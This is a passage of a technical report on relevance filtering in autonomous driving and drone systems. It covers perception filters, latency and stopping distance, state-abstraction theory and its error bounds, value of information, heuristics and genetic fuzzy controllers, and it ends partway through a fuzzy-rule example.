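# Relevance filtering in fast autonomous systems and its safety costs

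## What relevance filtering is and why fast systems use it

A relevance filter is a step in an autonomous system that removes or downgrades inputs judged not to matter for the current decision. Driverless cars, drones and mobile robots use these filters because their sensors produce more data than an on-board computer can examine before the next decision is due. Some filters are explicit modules with a threshold that an engineer chose. Others are side effects of a design, such as a fixed number of slots for other road users or a camera that the software never reads. Both kinds save computation but can discard an input that should have changed the decision.

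### From sensing to action

A car about to turn right at a crowded city junction may have fifty other road users within range of its sensors, including queueing cars, people on the crossing, delivery vans, and a cyclist coming up from behind on the car's right. Engineers call each of these road users an agent and the car itself the ego vehicle. The cyclist matters more than most of the other agents because the turn will cut across the cyclist's path.

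Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second, and the system starts discarding data at once. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, part of the documentation of an open-source driving system, describes a filter that uses a detailed map to remove lidar points outside the road surface and junctions. If the cyclist is on a path that the map does not count as road, the filter removes the cyclist from the lidar data. A system can also leave out camera views. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined the code of an open driving model from the chip company NVIDIA and list four cameras (front, front-zoom, left and right) as its input. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a link between sensors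 and software that overwrites old frames with new ones, so a slow program skips the frames it had no time to process. They consider fresh data safer than complete data at speed.

Many newer systems use transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They cut each image into patches and turn the patches into tokens, which are lists of numbers. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, which turns an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, so seven cameras produce 1,120 tokens at every timestep. An alternative encoding in the same paper represents all seven views with 288 tokens. That method still uses every image, whereas token pruning deletes some tokens.

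Detection software then groups the data into objects, usually boxes with a type, a position and a confidence score. Autoware.Auto, another open-source system, has a filter called *off_map_obstacles_filter* that deletes any box that doesn't substantially overlap the map. Tracking links the remaining boxes over time to give each agent a speed and a heading, and prediction extends the tracks a few seconds into the future.

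Some planners drop whole agents at around this point. *CoPlanner* (2025), a research planner (the component that chooses the vehicle's path and speed), keeps the 32 nearest agents within 100 metres and predicts the movements of only the ten nearest. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) also encodes the nearest 32. At the junction, 18 of the fifty agents would never reach such a planner, and a fast cyclist thirty metres back could be left out in favour of a closer pedestrian standing still on the corner. According to *SURE-Val* (2023), a study of how to define relevance, planners built on neural networks commonly define relevance implicitly, by limiting their input to a region or to a number of objects.

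Planning is often split into smaller decisions that use different variables. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) compares sixteen planners in which one component picks a path and another sets the speed and any departure from that path. The path component treats stationary agents as obstacles. Only the second component receives moving agents, so the cyclist can make the car slow down or shift sideways but does not affect the initial path. Genetic fuzzy trees, which are controllers that combine many small sets of rules, also limit each set to a few variables. Finally, control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

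Real systems are less orderly than this sequence. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes chains of processing that run in parallel, merge data with different timestamps and converge only at planning. Companies also increasingly train the stages together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) for unusual scenes, and a decoder that uses both to predict other road users' behavior and generate a path. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the fast encoder learns during training which information about an object to keep. Such a system still filters information, but its rule is harder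 to inspect because no engineer wrote it.

### Why more inputs cost more time

The computation needed to examine a scene grows with the number of things in it. In the Waymo paper *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019) note that the running time of models for tracking, prediction and recognition typically rises in proportion to the number of agents. One method they cite took between 0.5 and 1.2 seconds to predict the movements of just ten people.

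Other computations grow faster with the size of the input. *Prune2Drive* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a transformer compares every token with every other, so the work in that step grows with the square of the token count. Six cameras at 729 tokens each produce 4,374 tokens and some 19 million comparisons. Keeping a tenth of the tokens would reduce the comparisons to about a hundredth, although the model as a whole would save less because much of its work is in other steps. The work of planning can grow even faster. *Importance Filtering with Risk Models for Complex Driving Situations* (Puphal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023), from the Honda Research Institute, describes planners that predict several behaviours for each agent and plan for every predicted scenario. If each agent has three options, ten agents have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible joint futures, and fifty have about 7 ×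 10²³.

The price of all this work is latency, the time from an event in the world to the system's first physical response. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a slightly narrower measure, the cumulative delay from sensor input to actuator output, which leaves out the wait for the next sensor frame. Latency is a hazard in itself because the car keeps moving. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, write the stopping distance as

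d = v²/2a + vL

where v is the speed, a the maximum deceleration and L the latency. The second term is the distance the car covers before it begins to respond. At 40 miles per hour, He and Shi calculate, every 100 milliseconds adds 1.79 metres. They measured a mean of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a full-size vehicle, or about 9.3 metres at that speed. A model that reasons in words can take far longer: *FactorDrive* (2026) reports an average of 3.46 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor, in which the same car would travel 62 metres. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) accordingly calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control and leaves that to faster components.

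Weng and Yun also tested the effect in a driving simulator by delaying the commands of a camera-based controller. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed more than 90 per cent of its runs. At 150 milliseconds collisions rose sharply, and at 200 the car completed at most 8 per cent of runs and collided in at least 83 per cent. Each configuration had only twelve runs, and at the longer delays the controller also issued commands less often, so the figures do not isolate the effect of delay. The 150-millisecond threshold is also not a general limit. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports typical human reaction times at the wheel of 600 to 700 milliseconds, compared with 277 for an autonomous racing car's software. But controllers in other vehicles can also tolerate delay up to a point and then fail abruptly.

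Fast systems can also save time without dropping inputs. Passing messages between programs took 369 of the 522 milliseconds that He and Shi measured, and their faster link cut the total to 290 milliseconds. Jeon and colleagues cut the computing time of NVIDIA's model by up to 69 per cent by removing repeated reasoning and wasteful memory operations, while keeping the same cameras. A designer who discards road users to meet a deadline may be giving up safety to save time that better engineering would have saved.

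### Hard filters, prioritisation and noise reduction

A hard filter is a relevance filter that removes inputs before the system makes its decision. Puphal and colleagues propose one that calculates a risk value for each agent from its current state and expected path, then removes every agent whose risk is below a threshold. They sketch a chain of three such filters that would reduce 50 agents to 31, then 21, then 15, but they did not test it.

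Prioritisation processes less important inputs later or with less computation, but does not discard them. In the system of Refaat and colleagues, a ranking model orders all the agents before each planning cycle. The highest-ranked agents are processed by models that need more computation, and the rest by quicker, possibly less accurate ones. If the system ranks a cyclist too low, the planner works with a cruder forecast but can still plan around the cyclist. A hard filter that made the same mistake would remove the cyclist from the planner's input, and the planner would treat the lane as empty. *CoPlanner* combines both methods. It keeps the eleventh to the thirty-second agent as context without predicting their futures, and drops all agents beyond that.

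Noise reduction differs from relevance filtering because it corrects an input and keeps it, as when software smooths the jitter in the cyclist's measured position to estimate speed better. Puphal and colleagues also distinguish cleaning up a tracked agent's data from neglecting the agent. Lowering image resolution is harder to classify, since it isn't designed to remove any object but can still hide small ones. When Weng and Yun shrank the camera image to three quarters of its scale, their simulated car ran significantly more red lights while its lane keeping barely changed, because the traffic lights, unlike the lanes, were too small to withstand the loss of detail.

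### Three reasons for ignoring an input

The simplest reason for filtering is to save time. A system may be limited to 32 agents because its computer has limited time to process them, and choosing the nearest 32 is a quick way to guess which ones matter. With a faster computer, the designer could raise the limit.

Some filtering is meant to suppress false alarms rather than save computing time. Sensors report things that are not there, such as an obstacle that is only a stray reflection, and a car that braked for each one would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous to ride in or follow. Designers therefore ignore low-confidence detections or delay the response until more evidence arrives. The risk is that the object is real, as it was in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car's software had detected the pedestrian before the impact. *Object criticality for safer navigation*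 (2024) argues for keeping a doubtful detection if the object, were it real, could critically affect the driving task, and accepting some extra false positives. Better sensors would ease this problem, but a faster computer would help only if it provided the confirming evidence sooner.

A system may also discard an input because a formula or trained network rated it irrelevant to the decision, even though the detection is certain and there may be time to process it. Such scores are often used to save time, but they can also be used to improve planning. *Object criticality for safer navigation* starts from the idea that irrelevant objects may confuse a planner, and reports that removing them generally improved the planned path. Waymo prefers to determine relevance from data "rather than brittle human priors". Safety depends on whether the score matches the object's real effect, which a faster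 computer or sharper sensor cannot guarantee.

The sections that follow keep these three reasons apart, because a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

### Two kinds of error

A missed relevant input is one the filter removed that should have changed the decision. A needless inclusion is one the filter kept although it made no difference. Puphal and colleagues call these false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP). They measure misses with the true positive rate, TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of important agents the filter kept. A rate of one means the filter kept every important agent.

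Calculating that rate requires knowing which inputs were important. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) tests this directly by deleting one object from the scene, running the planning model again and measuring how far its expected positions shift. The result holds only for the planner used, as *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) points out for tests of this type. Coupling, where the right response to one input depends on the value of another, can also make the test misleading. If two pedestrians step out side by side, deleting either leaves the plan unchanged because the other still forces a stop, so testing one object at a time would rate both as irrelevant.

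The amount of input a filter removes is a poor guide to the harm it does. *MVPruner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving model that should brake for a red light. The model still makes the right decision without three unimportant camera views, but it makes an unsafe one when only the front view is removed.

If a filter misses an agent, the car may hit it, while Puphal and colleagues argue that including an agent needlessly only uses computing time and does not impair the system. This is true when the filter has time to spare. If the extra agents push the computer past its deadline, they also add latency, and a designer has to weigh the danger of reacting late against the danger of missing an agent. Theory can quantify this trade-off. The argument also fails for false-alarm suppression, where letting a false detection through can make the car brake hard for no reason.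 *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* placed false objects at different points around a car and found that the most dangerous positions were largely on the car's most likely path. Ignoring a real object would also be most dangerous at those positions.

### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work can establish conditions under which dropping an input cannot change the best decision, but its results apply only when those conditions hold. Designers' reports describe how a filter works and give their own assessment of it, usually without an outside check.

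In simulation, researchers can run the same scene with and without a given agent, which is impossible on a real road. Log replay does this with recorded drives, but Waymo considers it insufficient because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car. On one set of scenarios in *CoPlanner*, the human driver's recorded path scores 93.5 out of 100 when the other vehicles follow the recording and 80.3 when they respond.

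Benchmark experiments measure how much accuracy a system loses, over many images or questions, when it has less data to work with. The resulting averages are precise, but a single missed red light barely changes them. The benchmarks also filter objects by relevance. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* notes that the driving dataset KITTI scores only objects taller than a certain height in the image, and that nuScenes, another dataset, sets a distance limit for each class of object. Worst-case analysis covers the rare events that averages hide, but it treats many harmless objects as threats.

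Crash investigations reconstruct real failures in detail, but they cannot give a failure rate because they start from harm that has already happened. Recall and defect files cover far more vehicles in much less detail. The experiments mostly involve inputs dropped to save time, while the investigated crashes mostly involve detections set aside as possible false alarms. A good benchmark result for token pruning is therefore little evidence that a car is safe if it waits for confirmation before braking, and a crash caused by that wait is weak evidence against pruning.

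## Theory: when an input can be dropped safely

When a filter removes an input, the planner can no longer tell apart situations that differ only in that input. A car whose filter has deleted a cyclist treats the road the same way whether or not the cyclist is there. Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards) call this state abstraction, and they have established conditions under which it does no harm. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives an obvious case, in which a person deciding how to walk from the bedroom to the kitchen can ignore where their car is.

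### Merging situations without changing the best action

The theory uses a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s and chooses an action a, which earns a reward and leads, with certain probabilities, to a new state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value Q*(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the system takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

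Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the known kinds of abstraction into five types, according to what the merged states must have in common. Under the strictest type, merged states must have matching rewards and matching chances of what happens next. Under the loosest, they need only share a best action. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the main result: a planner that works with merged states still finds the best policy under four of the types, but can fail under the loosest. The least demanding of the four safe types merges two states s₁ and s₂ only if they share a best action a* and that action is worth the same in both:

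Q*(s₁, a*) = Q*(s₂, a*)

The second requirement matters because a planner also has to choose which states to head for. Suppose a car can take a short road that ends in a long queue or a slightly longer road that is clear. The best action on either road is to keep driving, so a filter that compared only best actions would merge the two. The planner would then have no reason to prefer the clear road and would take the short one. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) describes a four-state problem where the same failure occurs. Merging states hides that one of two moves leads to a worse state, so the learner picks that move for its larger immediate reward.

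A filter that affects only one choice among a fixed set of actions can meet a weaker condition. Elimelech and Indelman (2019), in *Simplified decision making in the belief space using belief sparsification*, score each candidate action a with an objective function J(ξ, a), where ξ is the robot's full estimate of its situation. The robot then picks an action using a simplified version of the problem, and the loss is

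J(ξ, a*) − J(ξ, aₛ*)

where a* is the action that is best on the full estimate and aₛ* the one that looks best in the simplified problem. If the simplification leaves the actions in the same order, the loss is zero, however much the scores themselves change. Their method also simplifies the estimate only for the purpose of choosing, and applies the chosen action to the full one. A car designed this way could leave a parked van out of one planning cycle without losing track of it. In a realistic test with a robot that mapped its surroundings while working out its own position, the method cut computing time significantly with practically no loss in the quality of the decisions.

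Jong and Stone define a variable as irrelevant in a given situation if some action remains best whatever value the variable takes. A cyclist is therefore irrelevant to a car if one action is best for every position and speed the cyclist might have. This may be true while the car waits at a red light, because it should stay put wherever the cyclist is, but it is no longer true once the light turns green and the car starts to turn. In Jong and Stone's simulated taxi, the passenger's destination is likewise irrelevant until the passenger is on board. A fixed list of unimportant inputs would be wrong in both cases.

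These results apply to abstractions whose properties can be checked. According to *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), most existing methods lack the theoretical tools to show that an abstraction preserves the best policy, especially when the abstraction is learned from data. The encoders in newer driving systems are abstractions of this kind because they learn from data what to keep.

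### How much approximate merging can cost

Two traffic scenes are almost never identical, so an exact condition would rarely allow a filter to drop anything. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, an updated version of a 2016 conference paper, therefore allow a planner to merge states that are merely similar. In their main case, merged states may differ in Q* by at most a small number ε for every action. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that in every state s

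V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

Here φ is the rule that assigns states to groups. V*(s) is the total discounted reward expected from state s under the best policy, and V^φ(s) is the same quantity under the policy that looked best after merging.

The proof has three parts. Merging can distort the value of an action by up to ε at each time step, and these errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). When the planner then compares two actions, it may overrate the one it picks and underrate the better one, each by up to that amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Finally, the planner can repeat the mistake at every later time step, which multiplies the loss by up to 1/(1 − γ).

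The guarantee weakens quickly as a system looks further ahead. Abel and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the largest possible total reward 1/(1 − γ) = 20 and the bound on lost reward 800ε. The bound allows a loss of 8 out of 20 at ε = 0.01 and a total loss at ε = 0.025. With γ = 0.99, which gives weight to events about five times as far ahead, it allows a total loss at ε = 0.005.

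Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. In a simple chain of ten states, Abel and colleagues found that merging reduced the number of states and left behaviour optimal. In a problem with randomly generated transitions, performance declined smoothly as ε rose, because many policies were nearly as good as the best one. In a version of the taxi problem, however, the number of states and the quality of the policy were fairly stable up to an ε of about 0.02 and then both fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task, because the taxi can't earn any reward once the merged states no longer contain the information needed to deliver the passenger. Avoiding a collision resembles the taxi problem more than the random one, since a planner that has lost the pedestrian's position has few good alternatives.

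The bound also presupposes that the designer knows Q*, which usually means having solved the problem already. Abel and colleagues cover a more practical case, in which a planner merges states whose immediate rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. A designer can check this without solving anything, but the bound is far looser:

[2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1)]/(1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of states. For 500 states and γ = 0.95 it becomes empty once ε reaches about 0.000003. So the similarity that is easy to measure gives almost no formal assurance, and the similarity that gives some assurance is hard to measure.

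### Small average losses and large rare ones

The bound holds in every state because ε is the largest difference between any two merged states. Tests of filters usually measure average error instead, which can be tiny even when the filter fails completely in a rare state.

Suppose a filter merges two states, one where the lane is clear and one where a pedestrian is in it, and the lane is clear 999 times out of 1,000. Driving on gives a reward of 1 if the lane is clear and 0 if it isn't, while braking gives 0.9 in both cases. In the model of Abel and colleagues, the reward in a merged state is a weighted average over the states inside it. If the weights match how often each state occurs, driving on scores 0.999 and braking scores 0.9, so the planner always drives on. Compared with the best action, this loses nothing when the lane is clear and 0.9 when the pedestrian is there, for an average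 loss of 0.0009. A harmless filter that made every journey slightly less comfortable could have the same average loss.

The value of driving on differs by 1 between the two states, so the worst-case figure, ε, is 1 and the guarantee is empty. But a designer can know this only after examining the state with the pedestrian.

Samples of past driving may not contain such a state. Walsh and colleagues propose a cautious method that solves a set of sample tasks and keeps any variable needed for at least one of them. They warn that the chosen variables may still be insufficient when the set is small or the new task is rare. If one drive in 1,000 depends on a certain variable, a sample of 100 drives has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such drive, in which case the method would discard the variable.

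### Inputs that matter only in combination

Coupling can make an input look useless on its own. Suppose a drone is about to pass directly above or below another aircraft, which may be climbing or descending. All four combinations are equally likely. The drone should manoeuvre only if the two are converging.

| Position of the other aircraft | Climbing | Descending |
|---|---|---|
| Above the drone | Hold course | Manoeuvre |
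| Below the drone | Manoeuvre | Hold course |

If the drone's only information is that the other aircraft is above it, the chance that it needs to manoeuvre stays at 50 per cent. The same is true if its only information is that the other aircraft is descending. A filter that scored each input separately by how much it changed this chance would give both a score of zero and discard them, even though together they determine whether the drone needs to manoeuvre.

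In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tested four definitions of relevance on this pattern, which logicians call exclusive or. Their example also included a duplicate of one needed input, like a second sensor that reports whether the aircraft is climbing. One definition rated every input irrelevant. Another rated every input relevant, including two that had no bearing on the answer. The other two kept only the input without a duplicate and rejected both copies of the duplicated input, although the decision requires one of them.

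John and colleagues therefore distinguish two degrees of relevance. An input is strongly relevant if removing it makes the prediction worse even when all other inputs remain. It is weakly relevant if removing it makes no difference when all the others remain, but makes the prediction worse when only some of them do. In the drone example with two climb sensors, the position is strongly relevant and each climb reading is weakly relevant. Testing the inputs by removing one at a time would make both sensors look dispensable, as with the two pedestrians who step out side by side, and a filter that dropped both would leave the drone unable to decide. Jong and Stone observe the same about duplicated variables.

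Even a true duplicate may be worth keeping. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, show that averaging two equally noisy, independent measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √2, or about 29 per cent. They also explain that scoring inputs one at a time is appealing because it requires only one score per input and a sort. Testing combinations takes far more computation, since with fifty agents there are 50 single deletions, 1,225 pairs and about 10¹⁵ subsets.

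John and colleagues recommend judging a set of inputs by running the actual decision algorithm on it. In one of their artificial problems, five inputs jointly determined the answer and five others were noise. Removing inputs step by step from the full set of ten cut the error of a decision-tree program from 50 per cent to zero. The number of runs needed can grow with the square of the number of inputs, which is feasible during design but not between two camera frames. Designers can also build in couplings by hand by sending inputs that belong together to the same component, a choice central to genetic fuzzy trees such as the air-combat program ALPHA.

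### What an observation is worth

A relevant input may still not be worth the time it takes to process. Decision theorists express its worth as the value of information: the expected result of deciding with the observation minus the expected result of deciding without it. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a paper first published in 1991, derive it for medical diagnosis, but their formulas also fit a car that has a faint detection ahead. Let B be the benefit of braking if the detection is a real pedestrian, and C the cost of braking if it is not. Braking is the better choice when the probability of a real pedestrian exceeds

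p* = C/(C + B)

The calculation behind false-alarm suppression compares the benefit of braking for a real hazard, B, with the harm of braking unnecessarily, C. If B is 99 times C, the car should brake at any probability above 1 per cent. A system that does not brake below 50 per cent treats B and C as equal. Waiting can still make sense while the object is far away, since the next frame may show whether braking is needed and the delay adds little risk, but the case for waiting weakens as the distance shrinks.

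Now suppose the probability is 0.5 per cent and the car could run a slower, more careful check. If the check would move the probability to either 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the higher result would make the car brake, and the check is worth about a third of C. If it would move the probability only to 0.8 or 0.2 per cent, the car would drive on either way, and the check is worth nothing. An observation has value only if some possible result would change the decision. The car should run the check when its value exceeds the expected loss from the delay.

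If a system updates its probabilities correctly, information that takes no time or computation to process never lowers the expected result. A relevance filter can therefore be justified only by the time and computation that processing takes, or by flaws in how the system uses what it knows.

Coupling also affects the value of information. Heckerman and colleagues note that the usual shortcut values each observation as if the system would act immediately afterwards. A system using it can stop gathering evidence too early, because two observations may be worth making together when neither is worth making alone. Valuing every possible sequence of observations is intractable because the number of sequences grows exponentially. Their alternative ranks the observations by individual value and then evaluates the top two together, the top three, and so on. But it assumes that the observations are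 independent once the true answer is known. The drone's two inputs violate that assumption, and the method would value the pair at zero unless the designer had grouped them beforehand. Heckerman and colleagues also cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease in which the shortcut did not significantly reduce accuracy.

### The cost of finding out what matters

A filter saves time only if judging relevance takes less time than the processing it avoids. Suppose a planner spends 10 milliseconds on each of fifty agents, or 0.5 seconds in total, and the designer wants to cut this to 0.3 seconds by keeping only fifteen. Processing those fifteen takes 0.15 seconds, which leaves 0.15 seconds to score all fifty, or 3 milliseconds each. If scoring an agent requires planning once with it and once without it, the filter will almost certainly take longer than the work it replaces.

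The same difficulty affects exact conditions for state abstraction that refer to the best action and its value. According to Abel and colleagues, exact abstraction often requires solving for optimal behaviour, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". Jong and Stone's taxi problem has only 500 states, but to detect that the destination is irrelevant until the passenger is picked up, they had a learning program solve the whole task 25 times. Each solution took about 75,000 steps, for a total of nearly 1.9 million.

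*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) analyses metareasoning, the problem of deciding when to think and when to act. A drone has to counteract gravity while it computes, and a Mars rover that plans for too long may be caught by a sandstorm. The system should think for one more step when doing so gives a better expected long-run outcome than acting now, and the value of computation is the difference between the two outcomes. Lin proves that finding the ideal balance is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself. In practice that is still appreciably more work than just solving the planning problem, and may involve solving it along the way. The system would also have to decide how long to spend on metareasoning, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

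Lin's practical methods avoid the regress by assuming, at each step, that the system will not think again after the next step. They performed best on problems where there was a lot to gain from choosing well between thinking and acting. Consistent with this, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes that perfect metareasoning is likely to do worse than none in many settings, because it reaches the same solution with more computation, but that a limited amount can do better than either.

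This gives some support to crude rules such as keeping the nearest 32 agents. Such a rule takes almost no time, though the theory does not guarantee that the nearest agents are the ones that matter. A designer can also do the slow computation in advance. Walsh and colleagues report "admittedly daunting discovery times" for two of the five types of abstraction, which require the optimal values for every sample task, but argue that the time is justified because later tasks can reuse the result. This saves time if the later tasks resemble the earlier ones, but it shifts the risk to situations that the designer's sample did not contain.

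### A worked example: faster braking against missed pedestrians

The stopping-distance formula d = v²/2a + vL, where L is the response time, lets us compare the benefit of a faster response with the harm from misses. For example, a pedestrian appears 33 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at a = 8 m/s². Braking alone takes 20²/16 = 25 metres.

Without a filter, the latency L is 0.5 seconds. The car covers 10 metres before it responds and needs 35 metres in total to stop. It brakes over the remaining 23 metres and hits the pedestrian at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 23) = √32, or about 5.7 metres per second. With a filter that cuts the latency to 0.3 seconds, the car stops in 31 metres, two metres short of the pedestrian. But if the filter drops the pedestrian, the car doesn't brake at all and hits them at 20 metres per second.

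Let harm grow with the square of the impact speed, and let m be the miss rate, the share of encounters in which the filter drops the pedestrian. The unfiltered car causes 32 units of harm in every encounter. The filtered car causes 400 units in a share m of encounters and none in the rest. The two are equal when

400m = 32, so m = 0.08

The filter reduces harm if it misses fewer than 8 per cent of pedestrians.

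That result assumes that every encounter is this tight. Suppose only one in a hundred is, and that in the other 99 the pedestrian appears far enough ahead for the unfiltered car to stop too. The unfiltered car's average harm falls to 0.32. The filtered car's average stays at 400m, because the filter can drop a pedestrian in any encounter, including the 99 in which the unfiltered car would have stopped. The break-even miss rate is now 0.08 per cent, or one pedestrian in 1,250. More generally, it is 8 per cent multiplied by the share of encounters in which the faster response reduces harm.

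The calculation also assumes that the pedestrian stands still in the car's path, that the car brakes at full force in a straight line, that misses are as likely in easy encounters as in tight ones, and that a dropped pedestrian stays dropped until the impact. Finally, it assumes that only the filter can save the 0.2 seconds. If better engineering could save them without discarding anything, as the faster messaging link in the previous section did on one vehicle, the filter would have no benefit to offset its misses, and the break-even rate would be zero.

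The break-even rate is much higher when misses are temporary. If the filter re-evaluates every agent in each planning cycle and readmits a missed pedestrian half a second late, the car responds after 0.8 seconds, brakes over the last 17 metres and hits the pedestrian at √128, or about 11.3 metres per second. In tight encounters the break-even rate rises to 32/128, or 25 per cent. If the other 99 pedestrians appear at least 41 metres ahead, the car can stop for them even when it responds late, so the break-even rate remains 25 per cent however rare the tight encounters are. That is about 300 times the rate for permanent misses. How long a filter's mistakes last can therefore matter more than how often it makes them, but a miss rate measured on single frames does not measure duration.

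The break-even rates also depend on how harm grows with impact speed. If harm grew with the fourth power of speed, the rates for permanent misses would fall to 0.64 per cent when every encounter is tight and 0.0064 per cent when one in a hundred is.

### When ignoring information improves decisions

Psychologists who study simple decision rules, or heuristics, dispute the view taken so far in this report that dropped information is a loss the designer accepts in exchange for speed. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews evidence that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy, and examines in which environments a given rule succeeds or fails.

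Their explanation is statistical. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, connect it to two sources of error in prediction. A rule that ignores a useful input is biased, because it is wrong in a systematic way. A rule that uses the input has to estimate from past cases how much weight to give it, and that estimate varies with the cases that happened to be available. In a simple linear model with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, ignoring an input with true weight β adds β² to the expected squared error. Estimating the weight from n cases with noise of variance σ² adds about σ²/n. Ignoring the input is therefore better when

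β² < σ²/n

With β = 0.1 and σ² = 1, ignoring the input adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. Estimating its weight from 25 cases adds 0.04, so leaving the input out predicts better. With 400 cases, estimating the weight adds only 0.0025, so using the input predicts better.

This effect also occurs in planning. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh study how to choose the level of abstraction when data are limited. A finer description of the world loses less information but leaves fewer examples of each state to learn from. This does not contradict the principle that free information never hurts, because that principle assumes the system can already use the information correctly.

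Dropping an input helps when its effect is weak, the data are noisy and the examples are few. This advantage is more plausible for a weak cue, such as using another car's colour to predict whether it will change lanes, than for a pedestrian in the car's path. The pedestrian has a large effect on the right action, and the designer knows this from physics and doesn't need to estimate it from a small sample.

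One of the best-known examples in this literature, and one close to robot control, is catching a ball. A player who runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant will arrive where the ball comes down without computing the spot. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo Heuristicus*, add that bats, birds and dragonflies use a constant angle to intercept prey or mates. The rule is fast and ignores nearly everything about the ball's flight, but it works only once the player has picked out the ball. The example shows that a system may need only one measurement of a relevant object. It is not evidence that the system can safely ignore other objects.

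These results may not extend to rare, severe harms. Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Good judgments do not require complex cognition*, argue that simple strategies work well even for decisions with grave consequences, such as whether a patient needs to go to the coronary care unit, because simplicity makes the strategies robust. But a hospital makes that decision often enough to count both missed heart attacks and needless admissions, and can adjust the rule accordingly. A designer has few cases to count when a road hazard occurs once in millions of kilometres. The formula for squared error also averages over all cases, so a rule can perform best on average and still fail in nearly all the rare ones, like the filter that merged the clear lane with the occupied one.

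A complicated model trained on very few examples of a hazard may misjudge it badly, and a simple rule, such as braking for any solid object in the car's path, may be more reliable. That rule still responds to the object but ignores what it is, how certain its classification is and where it came from. Worst-case relevance criteria similarly keep any agent that could physically reach the ego vehicle's path in time.

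## Genetic fuzzy trees: designers' reports and simulated air combat

A genetic fuzzy tree is a controller that splits a large decision into many small ones and gives each of them only a few of the available inputs. Nicholas Ernest developed the method at the University of Cincinnati, and its best-known use is ALPHA, a program that flies groups of simulated fighter aircraft. In the university's press release *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), Ernest says that people manage complex tasks by "only considering the relevant variables for each sub-decision" and that AI should do the same. The designer chooses those variables in advance, so filtering takes no computing time during a flight. But the choice is the same in every situation, so the controller cannot recover an input that the designer wrongly left out of a decision.

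### Fuzzy sets, rules and the growth in rules

An ordinary rule might treat a missile as near if it is less than 20 kilometres away, so the controller's output would jump when the missile crossed that threshold. A fuzzy set replaces the threshold with a membership function, which gives every distance a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose a controller that rates threats has three sets for distance: "near" peaks at 0 kilometres, "medium" at 20 and "far" at 40. Each membership falls in a straight line from 1 at its peak to 0 at any neighbouring peak. A missile 15 kilometres away is then 0.25 near and 0.75 medium. The controller's sets for closing speed work the same way, with "slow", "moderate" and "fast" peaking at 0, 300 and 600 metres per second. A missile closing at 450 metres per second is 0.5 moderate and 0.5 fast.

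The rules take the form "if the distance is near and the closing speed is fast, the threat is 100 per cent". Four rules apply to this missile at once, and each has a weight equal to the product of its two memberships.

| Distance | Closing speed | Weight | Threat under this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Moderate | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 80% |
| Near | Fast | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 100% |
| Medium | Moderate | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 40% |
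| Medium | Fast | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 60% |

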